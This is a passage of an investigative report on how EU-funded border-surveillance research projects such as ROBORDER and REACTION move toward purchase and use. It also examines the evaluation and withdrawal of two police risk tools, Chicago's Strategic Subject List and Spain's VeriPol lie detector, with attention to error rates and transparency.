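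Even the first reading has a statistical drawback, because an anomaly is only something unusual and some travellers will always be the most unusual. If the software marked the 1% whose behaviour differed most from the rest, it would mark 10,000 people in every million, whether or not any of them had done something wrong. Families with small children, people with disabilities and first-time travellers may well be among them. AlgorithmWatch's *The EU’s empty promises on sustainable border AI* lists CarMen and PopEye among the projects that could profoundly change how Europe manages people's movement. CarMen's grant ends in August 2027. If its partners publish their results, it should be clear by then whether they measure how often the software marks harmless travellers.

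## How research results reach purchase and daily use

When a research grant ends, the partners usually have a prototype that no authority can rely on yet. Somebody still has to pay for finishing it, connecting it to existing systems, training staff and repairing it for years. There is no sign that any of the lie detectors got that far. Other results of EU research have attracted a second round of money, and they can take one or more of these routes:

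| Route | Who pays | Who decides | What passes on | Is independent proof of accuracy required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another research grant | EU research programme, sometimes with partners' own money | The Commission, on the basis of experts' scores | Code, designs, experienced staff | No |
| Pre-commercial procurement | Public buyers, usually with an EU grant | The buyers | Prototypes, test results, specifications | Only if the buyers ask for it |
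| EU border and internal security funds | The EU, with a national share | Governments, or the Commission for special calls | Prototypes, specifications, contacts with suppliers | No |
| National tender | The national budget, often with EU funds | The authority that buys | Finished product, training | Only if the specification demands it |
| Free police software | EU grants pay for finishing the software | Each police force | Working software | No |

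The last column covers tests by people who neither built the tool nor hope to use it. All of these routes also include other kinds of test, and the EU's AI Act requires further checks for some systems.

### New grants and joint development

The simplest way to continue a project's work is to win another research grant. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move*, components from TRESSPASS, ROBORDER and two other projects would reach the market if the technology of newer border projects went into operation. Border guards from six countries helped shape the proposal for one of these newer projects, a surveillance project called BorderForce. A new panel of experts scores each proposal, but it may take an earlier project's successful completion as a sign that its components work.

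The European Commission also plans for authorities to use research results before the research has begun. In a 2024 Horizon topic on linking the command systems of different border authorities, available on CORDIS, it wrote that authorities "should plan to take up the results" with money from the EU's border fund, provided that the project reached its goals and the law allowed the use. The project partners largely set those goals themselves in their proposal.

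A 2027 funding topic, also listed on CORDIS, is for small companies with mature security products. Police forces and other users are to take part as "validator and potential first-adopter". A force that may have to use a product has a good reason not to validate a useless one. But it will have spent months helping to develop the product, and few forces have staff who know how to measure error rates.

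The Commission also brings developers and authorities together. In September 2025 it helped organise a demonstration in Turku, Finland, of 19 prototypes from 14 member states (European Commission, *European innovation strengthens border management with new EU technology*, 2025). Frontex gives its own grants of up to €60,000 for prototypes that take six to twelve months to build (Frontex, *EU research*).

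In a pre-commercial procurement, several public authorities jointly hire competing companies to develop something that is not yet on the market. The companies first submit designs. The best of them build prototypes, and at least two normally go on to test a small batch of early products. The companies keep the rights to their inventions, and the authorities may use the results. To buy the finished product in quantity, the authorities need a separate tender, which other suppliers can also enter.

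This route gives buyers the best chance to find out whether a tool works, because they control the tests and can put rival prototypes through the same ones. But they also choose what to measure, and could test only whether guards like the tool, as happened in most of the lie detector pilots.

Frontex has paid for trials more directly. In 2025 it invited offers to run a trial of drones at sea, which it classed as research and development services and valued at an estimated €3 million. According to the notice by Frontex (2025), the contractor's work includes assessing performance, cost-efficiency and reliability.

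Another Frontex trial, in the summer of 2025, shows how a pilot can turn into use. *Greece, a Testing Ground for Smart Surveillance Technologies* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation by journalists from four countries, describes how drons from the American company Shield AI watched the Bulgarian-Turkish border for 60 days. They sent live video to a command centre, where the system alerted police to attempted crossings. The people filmed had not volunteered, and an alert could lead to an arrest, so the trial was in effect a deployment. Niovi Vavoula, who teaches cyber policy at the University of Luxembourg, told the journalists that such a trial is "past the purely testing research phase".

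Frontex said the pilot had contributed to "a visible reduction or temporary stop of criminal activities". In its reply, as the journalists quote it, Frontex does not compare the pilot area with a similar stretch of border without drones. The reduction may be real, but people may also have crossed somewhere else.

### The EU's border and security funds

The Border Management and Visa Policy Instrument, or border fund, has €6.7 billion for 2021–2027, about €960 million a year. The research programme's border topics average about €26 million a year for 2026 and 2027. Governments therefore have far more EU money to buy equipment than researchers have to invent it, and they can spend most of that money on products already on the market. The Internal Security Fund serves the same purpose for policing. The Commission has proposed €15.4 billion for border management in 2028–2034.

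Governments spend most of the money through national programmes, which the Commission approves. The Commission keeps some back for "specific actions", for which governments apply separately. The border fund had one such call for putting research results to use, and the European Commission's *Notification letter* (2024) contains a decision on it. Estonia won €4.48 million for a position near the Russian border meant to detect drones and bring them down. It consists of a mast with sensors and jammers, and a container with a weapon.

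The Commission recommended that Estonia explain how the project complements an earlier one, show how it fits national plans, and present it to other countries and Frontex. None of these recommendations concerned proof that the equipment works, although the project is partly meant to find that out. The Commission also didn't name a research project that the equipment came from. The call gave preference to technology from EU-funded research but didn't require it.

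The Internal Security Fund has been stricter about the origins of what it funds. The European Commission's *Launch of the call for expression of interest* (2024) offered €2 million for AI in police work, enough for two to ten grants of its preferred size. Projects had to build on earlier research, and the Commission listed examples from its own programmes, including projects on cybercrime, child sexual abuse and disinformation. Applicants could not use the money to buy off-the-shelf products, except for minor parts. In return, the EU would pay up to 90% of the costs instead of the usual maximum of 75%. On a €1 million project, that cuts the government's own share from at least €250,000 to as little as €100,000.

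The call refers repeatedly to ethics, transparency and fundamental rights. Police forces could spend the money on testing and validating a tool, on "evaluating AI tools for operational maturity", or on installing it, so a force could go straight to installation. The Commission also recommended an online checker, run by Europol, that helps police see whether a tool complies with the AI Act. The checker is useful for reviewing legal duties, but it cannot show how often a tool is wrong.

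The funds also influence what governments want. Theofanis Papadopoulos, who heads the Greek authority that manages this money, told the journalists that the EU's calls are "fully oriented toward AI and E-surveillance", and that this gives governments a reason to follow. Recent decisions fit his description. The European Commission's *Launch of the call for expression of interest* (2025) announced a border fund call for drones and defences against drones. In October 2026 the Commission added €130 million for drone technology, according to Euronews' *EU adds €130 million to drone funding in border security push* (2026).

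### National tenders

An authority normally has to hold a tender for an expensive purchase, whatever the source of the money. It may first publish draft specifications and a budget and ask suppliers for comments. It then publishes the final specifications, receives offers and picks a winner by price, or by price and quality. Research can shape this process even when no code is transferred, because an authority can write what it learned in a consortium into the specifications.

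The Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection's *Προμήθεια πλωτών μέσων για εσωτερικά ύδατα με ενσωματωμένες κάμερες θερμικής απεικόνισης* (2026) is a tender for police patrol boats with built-in thermal cameras. The budget is €1,362,000, including training, and the ministry, which is responsible for the police, chooses the winner on price alone.

Buying the cheapest offer that meets a specification is sensible for boats, because the ministry can set minimum requirements and an inspector can check the boats against them on delivery. If a ministry bought software for spotting suspicious travellers this way, accuracy would count only if the specification set a maximum error rate and a method for measuring it.

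### Free software for police

Some software reaches police without a tender. EACTDA, the European Anti-Cybercrime Technology Development Association, is a non-profit whose members include police organisations, research institutes and companies. It uses grants from the Internal Security Fund to turn prototypes from research projects into finished programs. Police forces in the EU can then get these programs free through Europol's Tool Repository, an online collection of software for law enforcement.

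Free distribution suits a research institute, which has no sales staff. It also helps a small police force that may have no budget for a program that would save its investigators weeks of work. But without a purchase there is no specification and no competing offer, so there is one fewer occasion for somebody to ask for an error rate. The force can still test the program on closed cases, where it already knows the answers, before relying on it in new ones. Because the program is free, the test takes little more than staff time.

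The harm an error does depends on the program. When a program sorts seized files, an investigator can look at the files it picks out and usually see whether they are relevant. Mistakes would be much harder to catch in a program that rates people.

### ROBORDER

ROBORDER is one of the clearer cases of a research project that led to something further. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH), an institute in Thessaloniki, coordinated it. According to CORDIS's *Intelligent robots for border protection*, the project's aim was a "fully functional autonomous border surveillance system" of robots in the air, on land, on the water and under it. The robots were to work alone or in swarms, together with radar, cameras and devices that pick up phone signals.

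AlgorithmWatch's *ROBORDER* lists 27 organisations in the consortium, among them the Greek defence ministry, a NATO research body, police forces and drone manufacturers. The project's website announced tests in seven settings, including the Greek islands, the border between Estonia and Russia, and Northern Ireland. The partners later reported tests in Portugal, Bulgaria, Italy and Greece. In one scenario, ten people walked across a mock border, then split into two groups of five. In others, the system had to spot a van, a drone or a small boat. The Greek demonstration ran from 28 June to 1 July and covered illegal crossings by sea, according to ROBORDER.

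In a project document, the partners wrote that this work had met "all expectations". Outsiders can't check that, because REA blacked out the full account of the demonstrations before giving it to AlgorithmWatch. The partners' public summary on CORDIS mentions performance indicators but omits how many people the system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

Detecting people with a thermal camera has a sounder scientific basis than detecting lies, but error rates still matter. Suppose 500 moving things pass a system's cameras in one night, of which five are groups crossing the border and the rest are animals, farmers and patrols. If the system detects 95% of the groups and raises a false alarm for 4% of everything else, it will produce about five correct alarms and 20 false ones. Guards could manage that, since they can check the picture before sending anyone. It is harder for software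 to decide which of the people detected are a "threat", because a camera does not record intentions.

The partners wrote in their business plan, which AlgorithmWatch obtained with some passages blacked out, that ROBORDER was "not going to be market ready" at the end of the project and would be a prototype of something they could sell later. They had found no exact competitor and saw a strong business case. They described the system as a tool for Frontex, and CERTH had already presented it at a Frontex workshop on 26 June 2019, according to the slides in CERTH's *Autonomous Swarm of Heterogeneous Robots for Border Surveillance* (2019).

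### REACTION

The next grant came from the border fund and went to REACTION, a Greek and Cypriot project to watch borders with drones and other unmanned vehicles, using AI to detect and classify what they see. The Greek migration ministry coordinates the project.

| Stage | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|
| ROBORDER | May 2017 to August 2021 | €8.92 million, of which €8.00 million came from the EU |
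| REACTION, as the Greek government announced it in 2022 | Three years from November 2022 | €3.7 million |
| REACTION, the Cypriot part | April 2024 to December 2025 | €839,283 |
| REACTION, a purchase by the Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection | Consultation of suppliers in July 2026 | €750,000, including VAT |

These sums may overlap, so they don't add up to a total for the project.

KIOS, a University of Cyprus research centre that takes part in REACTION, describes the project on its page *REACTION* as based on the outcomes of ROBORDER and two smaller projects, CERETAB and AIDERS. The Cyprus Ministry of Interior, which manages the EU money in Cyprus, says the same. CERTH and the University of Athens took part in ROBORDER and are two of REACTION's eight partners.

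It is much less clear what REACTION took over. CERTH did not answer when AlgorithmWatch and a German television programme asked which results or components it was reusing. The drones at least seem to be different. *Artificial intelligence for border surveillance* (2022), an article on the project's launch, describes a plan to use ordinary quadcopters from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, which would analyse their recordings on board and follow people on their own. An employee of the consortium admitted to a journalist that this would be difficult because the drones have little power to spare. The team hoped for better results from another drone, which it had apparently partly built itself.

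The intended use has also widened. Horizon 2020 paid only for civilian research, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *ADM and People on the Move*, ROBORDER's researchers presented their system to future officers of the Greek Navy. The Commission replied that a military audience does not in itself call the project's civilian character into question, which is fair, since a talk to officers is not weapons research. But the Greek authorities expect the technology in REACTION to spread in the long term to all drones of the security forces and the armed forces. The civilian rule applied to ROBORDER's activities under its grant, so it gives travellers little protection from what a government does with the results.

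The partners aimed for technology readiness level 8, a complete and qualified system, after tests at real borders. According to EUobserver's *Smart Fortress Europe*, a senior Greek official said that REACTION would be operational in 2025. At least the police ministry's part was not operational that year. On 9 July 2026 the Greek state holding company, acting for the ministry, signed an invitation to suppliers, Ε.Ε.ΣΥ.Π.'s *Πρόσκληση για συμμετοχή σε προκαταρκτική διαβούλευση* (2026). The ministry published it the next day under the heading *Preliminary Public Consultation* (2026). Suppliers had 15 days to comment on the draft specifications and the budget.

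A consultation comes before the tender, so the ministry had not yet bought its part of the system almost five years after ROBORDER ended. There is no evidence that guards use REACTION in their daily work, though other partners may be further along. The invitation lists the Internal Security Fund as the source of the money, while the Cypriot partners name the border fund.

The consultation might have been a good time to ask for proof of performance. It was open to suppliers, who know what is feasible and what it costs, but who also benefit from specifications that their own products can meet.

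### What Greece bought and what it only tested

Journalists and campaigners often describe Greece as a testing ground. EUobserver quotes a report by the Border Violence Monitoring Network, a group of non-profits, that calls the Evros region on the Turkish border a "technological testing ground" for Europe. The term covers both research pilots and large systems that Greece bought for real use and that others may copy.

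Karaiskou, writing for the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, counts more than nine EU co-funded projects in six years in which Greece was a partner, a test site or both. In May 2024, for example, the consortium of BorderUAS, a €7 million project on drones and sensors, held its third pilot near the villages of Marasia and Nea Vyssa in Evros. The Hellenic Police (2024) helped run the pilot and called it a success.

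The systems in daily use have a different history:

| System | What it does | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated border surveillance in Evros | Radar, heat sensors and cameras on masts, with a range of up to 15 km | Bought with EU support; the Greek company Space Hellas led an expansion | In use |
| Centaur | Cameras with motion analysis, and drones, in migrant camps | Bought; companies including ESA Security and Byte delivered Centaur and Hyperion | In use |
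| Hyperion | Entry and exit checks in camps by card and fingerprint | Bought, as above | In use |
| E-Surveillance | Vehicles with thermal cameras and drones, and fixed posts, on the northern borders | A €35.4 million purchase modelled on the Evros system | Due to be fully operational in 2027 |
| THORAX | Combines data from the army, police and coast guard and uses machine learning to flag threats | A project of nearly €49 million; no research origin reported | Under development |
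| REACTION | Drones and other unmanned vehicles that detect and classify | ROBORDER and two other research projects | Consultation of suppliers in July 2026 |
| BorderUAS | Drones with advanced sensors | Horizon 2020 research | Pilots |

The purchased systems already affect people. EUobserver describes a police record of a group of migrants who crossed the Evros in an inflatable boat in the winter of 2022. The surveillance system had been tracking them since before they left Turkey, and it alerted a special police unit, which ambushed them when they came out of hiding. In the camp on Samos, a drone filmed a protest, the gates between sections locked, and police arrested five asylum seekers.

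None of these purchases needed a research grant. The EU's pandemic recovery fund pays for Centaur, according to the Greek Ministry of National Economy and Finance's *4η Τροποποίηση της Απόφασης Ένταξης του Έργου «ΚΕΝΤΑΥΡΟΣ»* (2026). Ordinary equipment is bought the same way. iefimerida's *Θερμικές κάμερες στη φύλαξη των συνόρων, από την ακτογραμμή έως τον Έβρο* (November 2026) reported plans for about 150 portable thermal cameras for the police, along with coast guard vehicles and boats for the Evros.

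The two groups are not entirely separate. Space Hellas, which expanded the Evros system, was also a partner in TRESSPASS. It may have learned something there that helped it as a supplier, but nobody has shown that it did. Installed systems can also influence research. According to the Greek authorities, REACTION is to connect to the platforms already installed in the camps and at the Evros police station. A research result is much easier to adopt if the control rooms, masts and networks are already there.

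Buying a system instead of developing it through research also means less outside scrutiny, since a Horizon project at least leaves a public record on CORDIS. The Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection opened E-Surveillance with a public *Preliminary market consultation* (2025), but the journalists found broad secrecy clauses in the tender documents. Daytime footage could be kept for 15 days, and thermal images had no explicit limit.

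### How much research is taken up

The Commission calls low uptake a constant problem, and the few figures available support that view. Only about one in nine of the completed FP7 projects that evaluators examined in 2015 had reported any registered intellectual property, but that count excludes unpatented software that authorities may be using.

Newer ways of counting uptake are too broad. When the European Commission approved Estonia's counter-drone project, it told the government to record the money under the code for "deployment or other follow-up of research projects". The call defines uptake as loosely as the research programme does, so a total based on that code would mix trials with systems that guards use every day.

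ROBORDER shows how much depends on the measure:

| What one counts | Result for ROBORDER |
|---|---|
| Plans to use the results | 69 by individual partners and 21 joint ones |
| A follow-up project with public money | Yes, REACTION |
| Purchase of the resulting system | Greek police ministry still consulting suppliers in July 2026 |
| Daily use by an authority | No evidence |

It succeeded by the first two measures but has so far led to nothing by the last. In its 2024 call for police AI, the Commission named the "limited visibility and traceability of successful research outcome" as one of the obstacles. If even the funder has trouble following results after a project ends, any percentage for uptake deserves caution.

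### What low uptake does and does not show

Most projects seem to end with a prototype and a report, which is a serious objection to the idea that research grants move bad technology smoothly into use by police and border guards. ROBORDER had €8 million from the EU, a second grant and a government that wanted its results, but it still hasn't produced a system in daily use, and the lie detectors did worse. A grant announcement usually doesn't mean that the technology will be deployed.

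Tools that fail to reach purchase or use are not necessarily bad. In its 2024 call, the Commission gave three examples of what holds research back, all of which can stop a good tool as easily as a bad one: too little money for the last stage of development, too little understanding of how to use public procurement, and results that are hard to find.

Suppose that researchers finish 100 tools, 30 of which don't measure what they are supposed to, and that authorities adopt one in ten without regard to validity. The authorities will have about ten tools, three of them worthless. If the Commission removes the obstacles to adoption and uptake doubles, they will have about 20 tools, six of them worthless. More money for the last stage is good policy only if some of it pays for tests that identify the worthless tools.

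Authorities filter out some faulty tools themselves, since guards will complain about a drone that crashes or a camera that keeps missing people. They can't filter out faulty lie detectors in the same way, because they seldom learn when one was wrong.

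## Two police tools that went into service

University researchers helped to build two tools that police forces adopted to judge people. In Chicago, the Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In Spain, VeriPol estimated from the wording of a robbery report whether it was made up.

US research grants paid for the Chicago list, but VeriPol seems to have been developed without one. The two most detailed journalistic accounts, AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* and Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), don't mention a research grant. University researchers developed the tool with a police officer who had access to police files.

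| | Strategic Subject List | VeriPol |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | One year from March 2013 | June 2017, in two cities |
| Ordinary use | Until 2019, in changing versions | October 2018 to October 2024 |
| First full assessment by outsiders | August 2016 | September 2024 |
| End | 1 November 2019 | 21 October 2024 |
| What ended it | The federal grant ran out | The interior ministry said it had no validity in court |

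### A research call that asked for evaluation

In 2009 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, invited police forces to try out predictive policing. This means using statistics to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved, and then acting on the estimate. Its call, *Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009), offered up to $200,000 for a year of planning and up to $3 million for carrying out the plan.

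The NIJ's call was stricter about evidence than the one behind iBorderCtrl. Applicants had to design their projects from the start to allow rigorous evaluation, and winners had to work with an independent evaluator whom the NIJ would choose and pay separately. But the evaluation was to measure "criminal justice outcomes and impacts", such as whether crime fell, which an evaluator could do without checking how often the predictions were right. Applicants' skills and experience counted for 50% of the score, and the quality of the design, including its suitability for evaluation, for 20%.

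Chicago's police won $196,406 in the planning round, one of seven awards (National Institute of Justice, 2009). The practical phase began in 2011 with $1.5 million (National Institute of Justice, 2010), and that grant later grew to $2,999,984 (National Institute of Justice, *Chicago Police Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Project*, 2011). The Bureau of Justice Assistance, another part of the justice department, then gave the police a "Smart Policing" grant to refine the model. The city's inspector general put all the federal grants at $3.8 million, so the Smart Policing grant was probably about $600,000.

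### How the list worked

The police first presented the project as a way to make predictions about places. In 2010, Government Technology described a system that would track incidents linked to known gang members and forecast where crime would concentrate. The researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led by medical imaging specialist Miles Wernick, then turned to making predictions about people.

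Their first version, from August 2012, was based on research showing that homicide victims tend to have been arrested together with other victims. It counted two kinds of link over five years. A man had a first-degree link if police had arrested him together with somebody who later died by homicide, and a second-degree link if they had arrested him with somebody who had in turn been arrested with a later victim. The model gave recent links more weight and estimated a risk that rose faster and faster with the number of links. For some people with many links, it put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. This was more likely a product of the formula's curve than a real risk, so the researchers capped the score at "500+".

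Police headquarters then edited the results. The list was meant to include the 20 highest-scoring people in each of the 22 districts and everyone else who scored 500 or more, but staff also used their own intelligence information to decide who went on it. On 26 March 2013 the list had 426 names. District commanders had to act on it and answer for the results at regular meetings, but headquarters gave them no specific instructions on what to do with the people listed.

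### RAND's evaluation

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the first year with its own NIJ award. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) report in *Predictions put into practice* that the design was second best from the start, because the police were not willing to put high-risk people on the list at random. Comparing those people with the ones left off would have been the cleanest test. Random assignment was feasible elsewhere. RAND reports that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used NIJ money to run an experiment in 2012 that assigned whole districts at random. The predictions did not reduce property crime there, compared with ordinary policing of recent trouble spots.

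In Chicago, the researchers made use of the fact that headquarters had left some high-scoring people off the list. They started from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not listed. They weighted this group so that it resembled the 426 in age, criminal record, past contact with the police and risk score, and they corrected for the differences that remained. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 273 people. They then followed everyone for a year:

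| Outcome | Listed people compared with similar unlisted people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 times | 0.96 |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times | 0.58 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 times | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | 0.01 |
| Any of these | 1.18 times | 0.58 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the list made no difference. Only the gap in arrests for shootings has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is based on nine listed people and five in the weighted group. Since the researchers tested five outcomes, a strict correction would multiply each p-value by five, and this gap would then narrowly miss the threshold.

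A simple explanation, though, is that the police looked at the list for possible suspects after a shooting, as they told the researchers. The list may therefore have helped to solve shootings, but it did not protect the people on it. Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence that police attention had provoked more violence.

The city had about 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list appeared. The researchers repeated the calculation with invented starting dates as far back as October 2012 and found similar falls, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

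The list also missed nearly all the people it was supposed to find. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year, three were among the 426 on the list. That was 0.7% of those listed, a rate 233 times that of the average resident. Because homicide is so rare, even a rate that high meant that more than 99% of the people listed were not killed.

Commanders mostly ignored the list. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where districts had to account for their work, and in more than two thirds nobody mentioned it. In interviews, commanders said they told officers to visit listed people or to make contact if they noticed them. Listed people were about 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one recorded stop or conversation with police. The researchers questioned whether this amounted to a prevention strategy.

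### The police's defence

The police had promoted the project long before the results were in. In 2014 a police commander, Jonathan Lewin, said that it "will become a national best practice" (The Washington Times, 2014). Wernick defended the method as unbiased and compared it to the discovery that smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer. Most smokers don't get the disease, but smoking raises the risk. The comparison fits police less well than doctors, because a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, while police may treat a person with a high score as a suspect.

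Five days after RAND's study appeared, the Chicago Police Department replied in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The police accepted that the programme had shown no benefit in its first months but called the findings outdated. They said RAND had studied Version 1, while they now used Version 5, which was more than three times as accurate. They also said that officers, who had previously just made contact with listed people, now visited them at home with community members and social workers, warned them of the danger and offered help. The police correctly pointed out that RAND had not tested the predictions themselves.

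That last point helps them less than they thought, because it means no outsider had established whether the predictions were good. The evidence came from the developers, who reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In RAND's study, 6.8% of the listed people were shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months, so the later model may have been much better. But use of the list could itself have caused part of the 29%. If officers look for suspects among high-scoring people, they will arrest more of those people for shootings, and each arrest will count as a correct prediction.

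Some of the police's other figures mean little. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) reports the police's claim that three out of four shooting victims in 2016 had been on a list of more than 1,000 people. By 2017 it was clear that far more people had scores. *Stuck in a Pattern*, by the technology and civil rights research group Upturn, counts almost 400,000 in data the city released, and finds that age affected the score most. In RAND's study year, 79% of Chicago's homicide victims had a criminal record. If the police counted every victim with a score, the share could have been three out of four even if the model ranked people at random.

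### What the inspector general found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers Versions 5 and 6, the last two versions of the model. Version 6 was renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model and sorted people into risk tiers. Anyone police had arrested in the previous four years got a score or tier, which came to 399,412 people in July 2018. A person arrested for speeding could have a score even though someone who had been shot but never arrested did not.

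All sworn officers and the sheriff's office had access to the scores, and prosecutors sometimes received them. District commanders could count a high score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports. People whom the police had visited at home because of a score could face harsher charges if they were arrested again, even if no court had ever convicted them. The inspector general concluded that the programme may in effect have punished people for crimes of which they had not been convicted.

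Problems with the data and training would have undermined even a good model. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so the scores did not reflect anything people did or suffered in that time. Some records contained crimes dated after the person's death, and others lacked the person's age at the latest arrest, a factor that strongly affected the score. The only training material for commanders described Version 3. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16.3% as members.

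The police had also misdescribed the model in their 2016 reply. They said it did not use gang membership, but the inspector general lists gang affiliation among the inputs of Version 5, the version then in use.

Neither the police nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5, although an extension of the federal grant specified that the money was for evaluating Versions 5 and 6. John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, writes in *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2024), slides for a workshop of the US National Academies, that the police never worked out how to act on the scores from Version 6. They stopped the work and had RAND evaluate their real-time crime centres instead, which are rooms where staff follow live information for officers on the street. The funder had demanded evidence twice, but the police replaced the version under study the first time and dropped the model the second.

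Unlike many critics, Hollywood thinks the public mistook the models for a list of bad people, when they mostly predicted who would become a victim. He regards the forecasts as statistically valid but too weak and general to guide action. They also weren't timely, since the danger to a person can change in days and the models ran months or years apart. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties organisation, responded to the inspector general's report by arguing that the police should never have used the databases, given years of public criticism and a study showing them to be ineffective. RAND's study supports the claim that they were ineffective in the programme's first year, but it didn't cover the later versions.

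### What ended the programme

In August 2019 the police told the inspector general that they would close the programme. According to the Daily Herald, they planned to stop when the federal grant ran out. The grant period ended on 30 September and the police switched the models off on 1 November. They had made no plan to pay for the models after the grant ended. They also did not have the algorithm, which the Illinois Institute of Technology still held.

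The programme continued for three more years after RAND's disappointing results, and Version 6 replaced Version 5 in January 2019. The criticism may have made it harder to justify spending the city's own money, but the inspector general's account records no decision to stop because the scores were inaccurate. The police said they might develop similar programmes in future.

### How VeriPol judged a report

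Miguel Camacho-Collados, a Spanish police officer with a doctorate in mathematics, and three university researchers developed VeriPol and described it in a 2018 article in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems*. Making a false report is a crime in Spain, and the police hoped the tool would save investigators' time and prevent insurance fraud, such as false claims that a robber took someone's phone.

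According to Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, the developers used 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 534 counted as true and 588 as false. Their software broke each report into words, sorted the words by type and discarded those that appeared in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the reports. The developers then used statistical methods to pick out the words that best separated true reports from false ones, and gave each word a weight. Words such as "lawyer", "insurance", "behind", "shoulder" and "helmet" made the software more likely to classify a report as false, while "bus", "number plate", "beard" and "thin" made it more likely to classify one as true.

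The pattern makes some sense. Someone who remembers the robber's beard was probably there, while a liar who says the attacker wore a helmet and came from behind doesn't have to describe him. But real robbers also wear helmets and attack from behind, and their victims can't describe them either.

The labels are the weakest part of the method. One officer with long experience of interrogation read all 1,122 reports over two years and decided which were false. The software learned to agree with that officer, and its accuracy measures how often it did. The developers argued that this was the best method available because nobody knew the real share of false reports. That difficulty is real, but the officer's labels may still be wrong.

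In the published results, VeriPol misjudged 5 of every 100 true reports and 11 of every 100 false ones, or about 92% accuracy overall. According to AlgorithmWatch, these results came from the training data. A test on other reports from the same collection would have been better, but those reports would still have the same officer's labels.

VeriPol also analysed the officers' wording, not the complainants' own. Officers told AlgorithmWatch that they never transcribe a statement exactly, and part of their VeriPol training taught them to write text that the program could process. Sheila Queralt, a forensic linguist in Barcelona, concluded that VeriPol had turned human uncertainty into machine uncertainty.

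### From two cities to the whole country

In June 2017 the developers tried VeriPol in Málaga and Murcia. When the program rated a report as probably false, officers questioned the person again, and in 83.54% of those cases the person confessed to lying. According to Best Practice AI, an online catalogue of AI uses, police closed 39 cases as false in Málaga and 25 in Murcia in one week. In earlier years the averages for all of June had been about 12 and 3.

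This is better evidence than the border pilots produced, because a confession is at least some check on the software's rating. But the developers did not report a comparison in which officers questioned people whose reports VeriPol had rated as true, so the extra interrogations alone may explain much of the rise. Some people may also have withdrawn true complaints after police accused them of lying. A fairer test would have given officers a mix of high-rated and low-rated reports without telling them which was which.

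The Spanish Police Foundation gave the research an award in December 2017, and the interior ministry announced in 2018 that all police stations would get the tool. By October 2020 the police had used it on about 84,000 complaints in some 240 stations and wanted to extend it to more crimes and to the Civil Guard, Spain's other national force.

In official statistics for 2015, 4% of robbery reports were classed as false. VeriPol's developers assumed that the true share was much higher because about four in five robberies remained unsolved. As a guide, they used the police department that was best at exposing false reports, which had classed 57% of its reports as false. If 57% of reports are false and the published error rates hold, about 96 of every 100 reports that VeriPol flags will be false. If 4% are false, only about 43 of every 100 will be.

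The figures from ordinary use are much closer to one in 25. In 2019 police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol and, using it together with other means, concluded that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. If those were the only false complaints, a tool with the published error rates would have flagged about 2,080 of them, along with some 2,370 honest ones. The police could have missed many false complaints, so honest complaints may have made up a smaller share of those flagged. The ministry never published how many people VeriPol had wrongly placed under suspicion.

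The ministry said VeriPol only supplemented an officer's judgement. It said an officer had to investigate after every result, and the police recorded a complaint as false only once the person admitted it. It added that robbery complaints and false reports had both fallen since 2018. Those declines would be consistent with VeriPol deterring false reports, but also with officers having stopped using it, as AlgorithmWatch suspected.

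### Criticism and withdrawal

Officers had doubts about VeriPol early on. Members of a police union and a police association told AlgorithmWatch that many colleagues had no training and that some found the program inaccurate. One said the word "pocketknife" could be enough for a report to count as true. The station in Vigo started using VeriPol in 2018 but later had to stop because its officers lacked training. In 2022 the police analysed only 3,762 complaints with VeriPol, 92% fewer than in 2019, and classed 511 (almost 14%) as false. That share may reflect officers by then using the program mainly on reports they already suspected.

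The most thorough criticism came from specialists in law, statistics and mathematics at two universities in Valencia. The Universitat de València published their report, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, in late September 2024, six years after the roll-out. According to Civio's summary, the researchers objected to the 57% assumption, the small sample for a country with about 60,000 violent robberies a year, and the lack of a protocol for using the tool. They also noted that the tool ignored differences in how people speak across Spain, and said it lacked transparency. They criticised its design and use but did not run a new test of its accuracy.

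In February 2023 Civio asked the interior ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications, and the ministry refused. That October, Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the information, and the ministry then sent links to press releases. In December 2024 Civio asked which stations had used the tool and what share of complaints it had classed as false. The ministry replied that the police had stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024.

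The stated reason for withdrawing VeriPol was that it had no validity in judicial proceedings. This is an odd reason to give after six years, because the ministry had earlier said that the program's verdict was never meant to be proof. Other explanations are at least as likely. Use had already collapsed, the Valencia report had come out a few weeks before, and the EU's new AI law, published that summer, sets stricter requirements for lie detection software. Nobody in authority has said that VeriPol was withdrawn because it was wrong too often.

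Unlike in Chicago, no funder had the right to insist on an evaluation. The requests for evidence came from journalists and academics, when the tool was already in police stations. The ministry also refused Civio's request for usage data, and a second complaint to the transparency council was still pending in March 2025.

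## What the law requires before and after deployment

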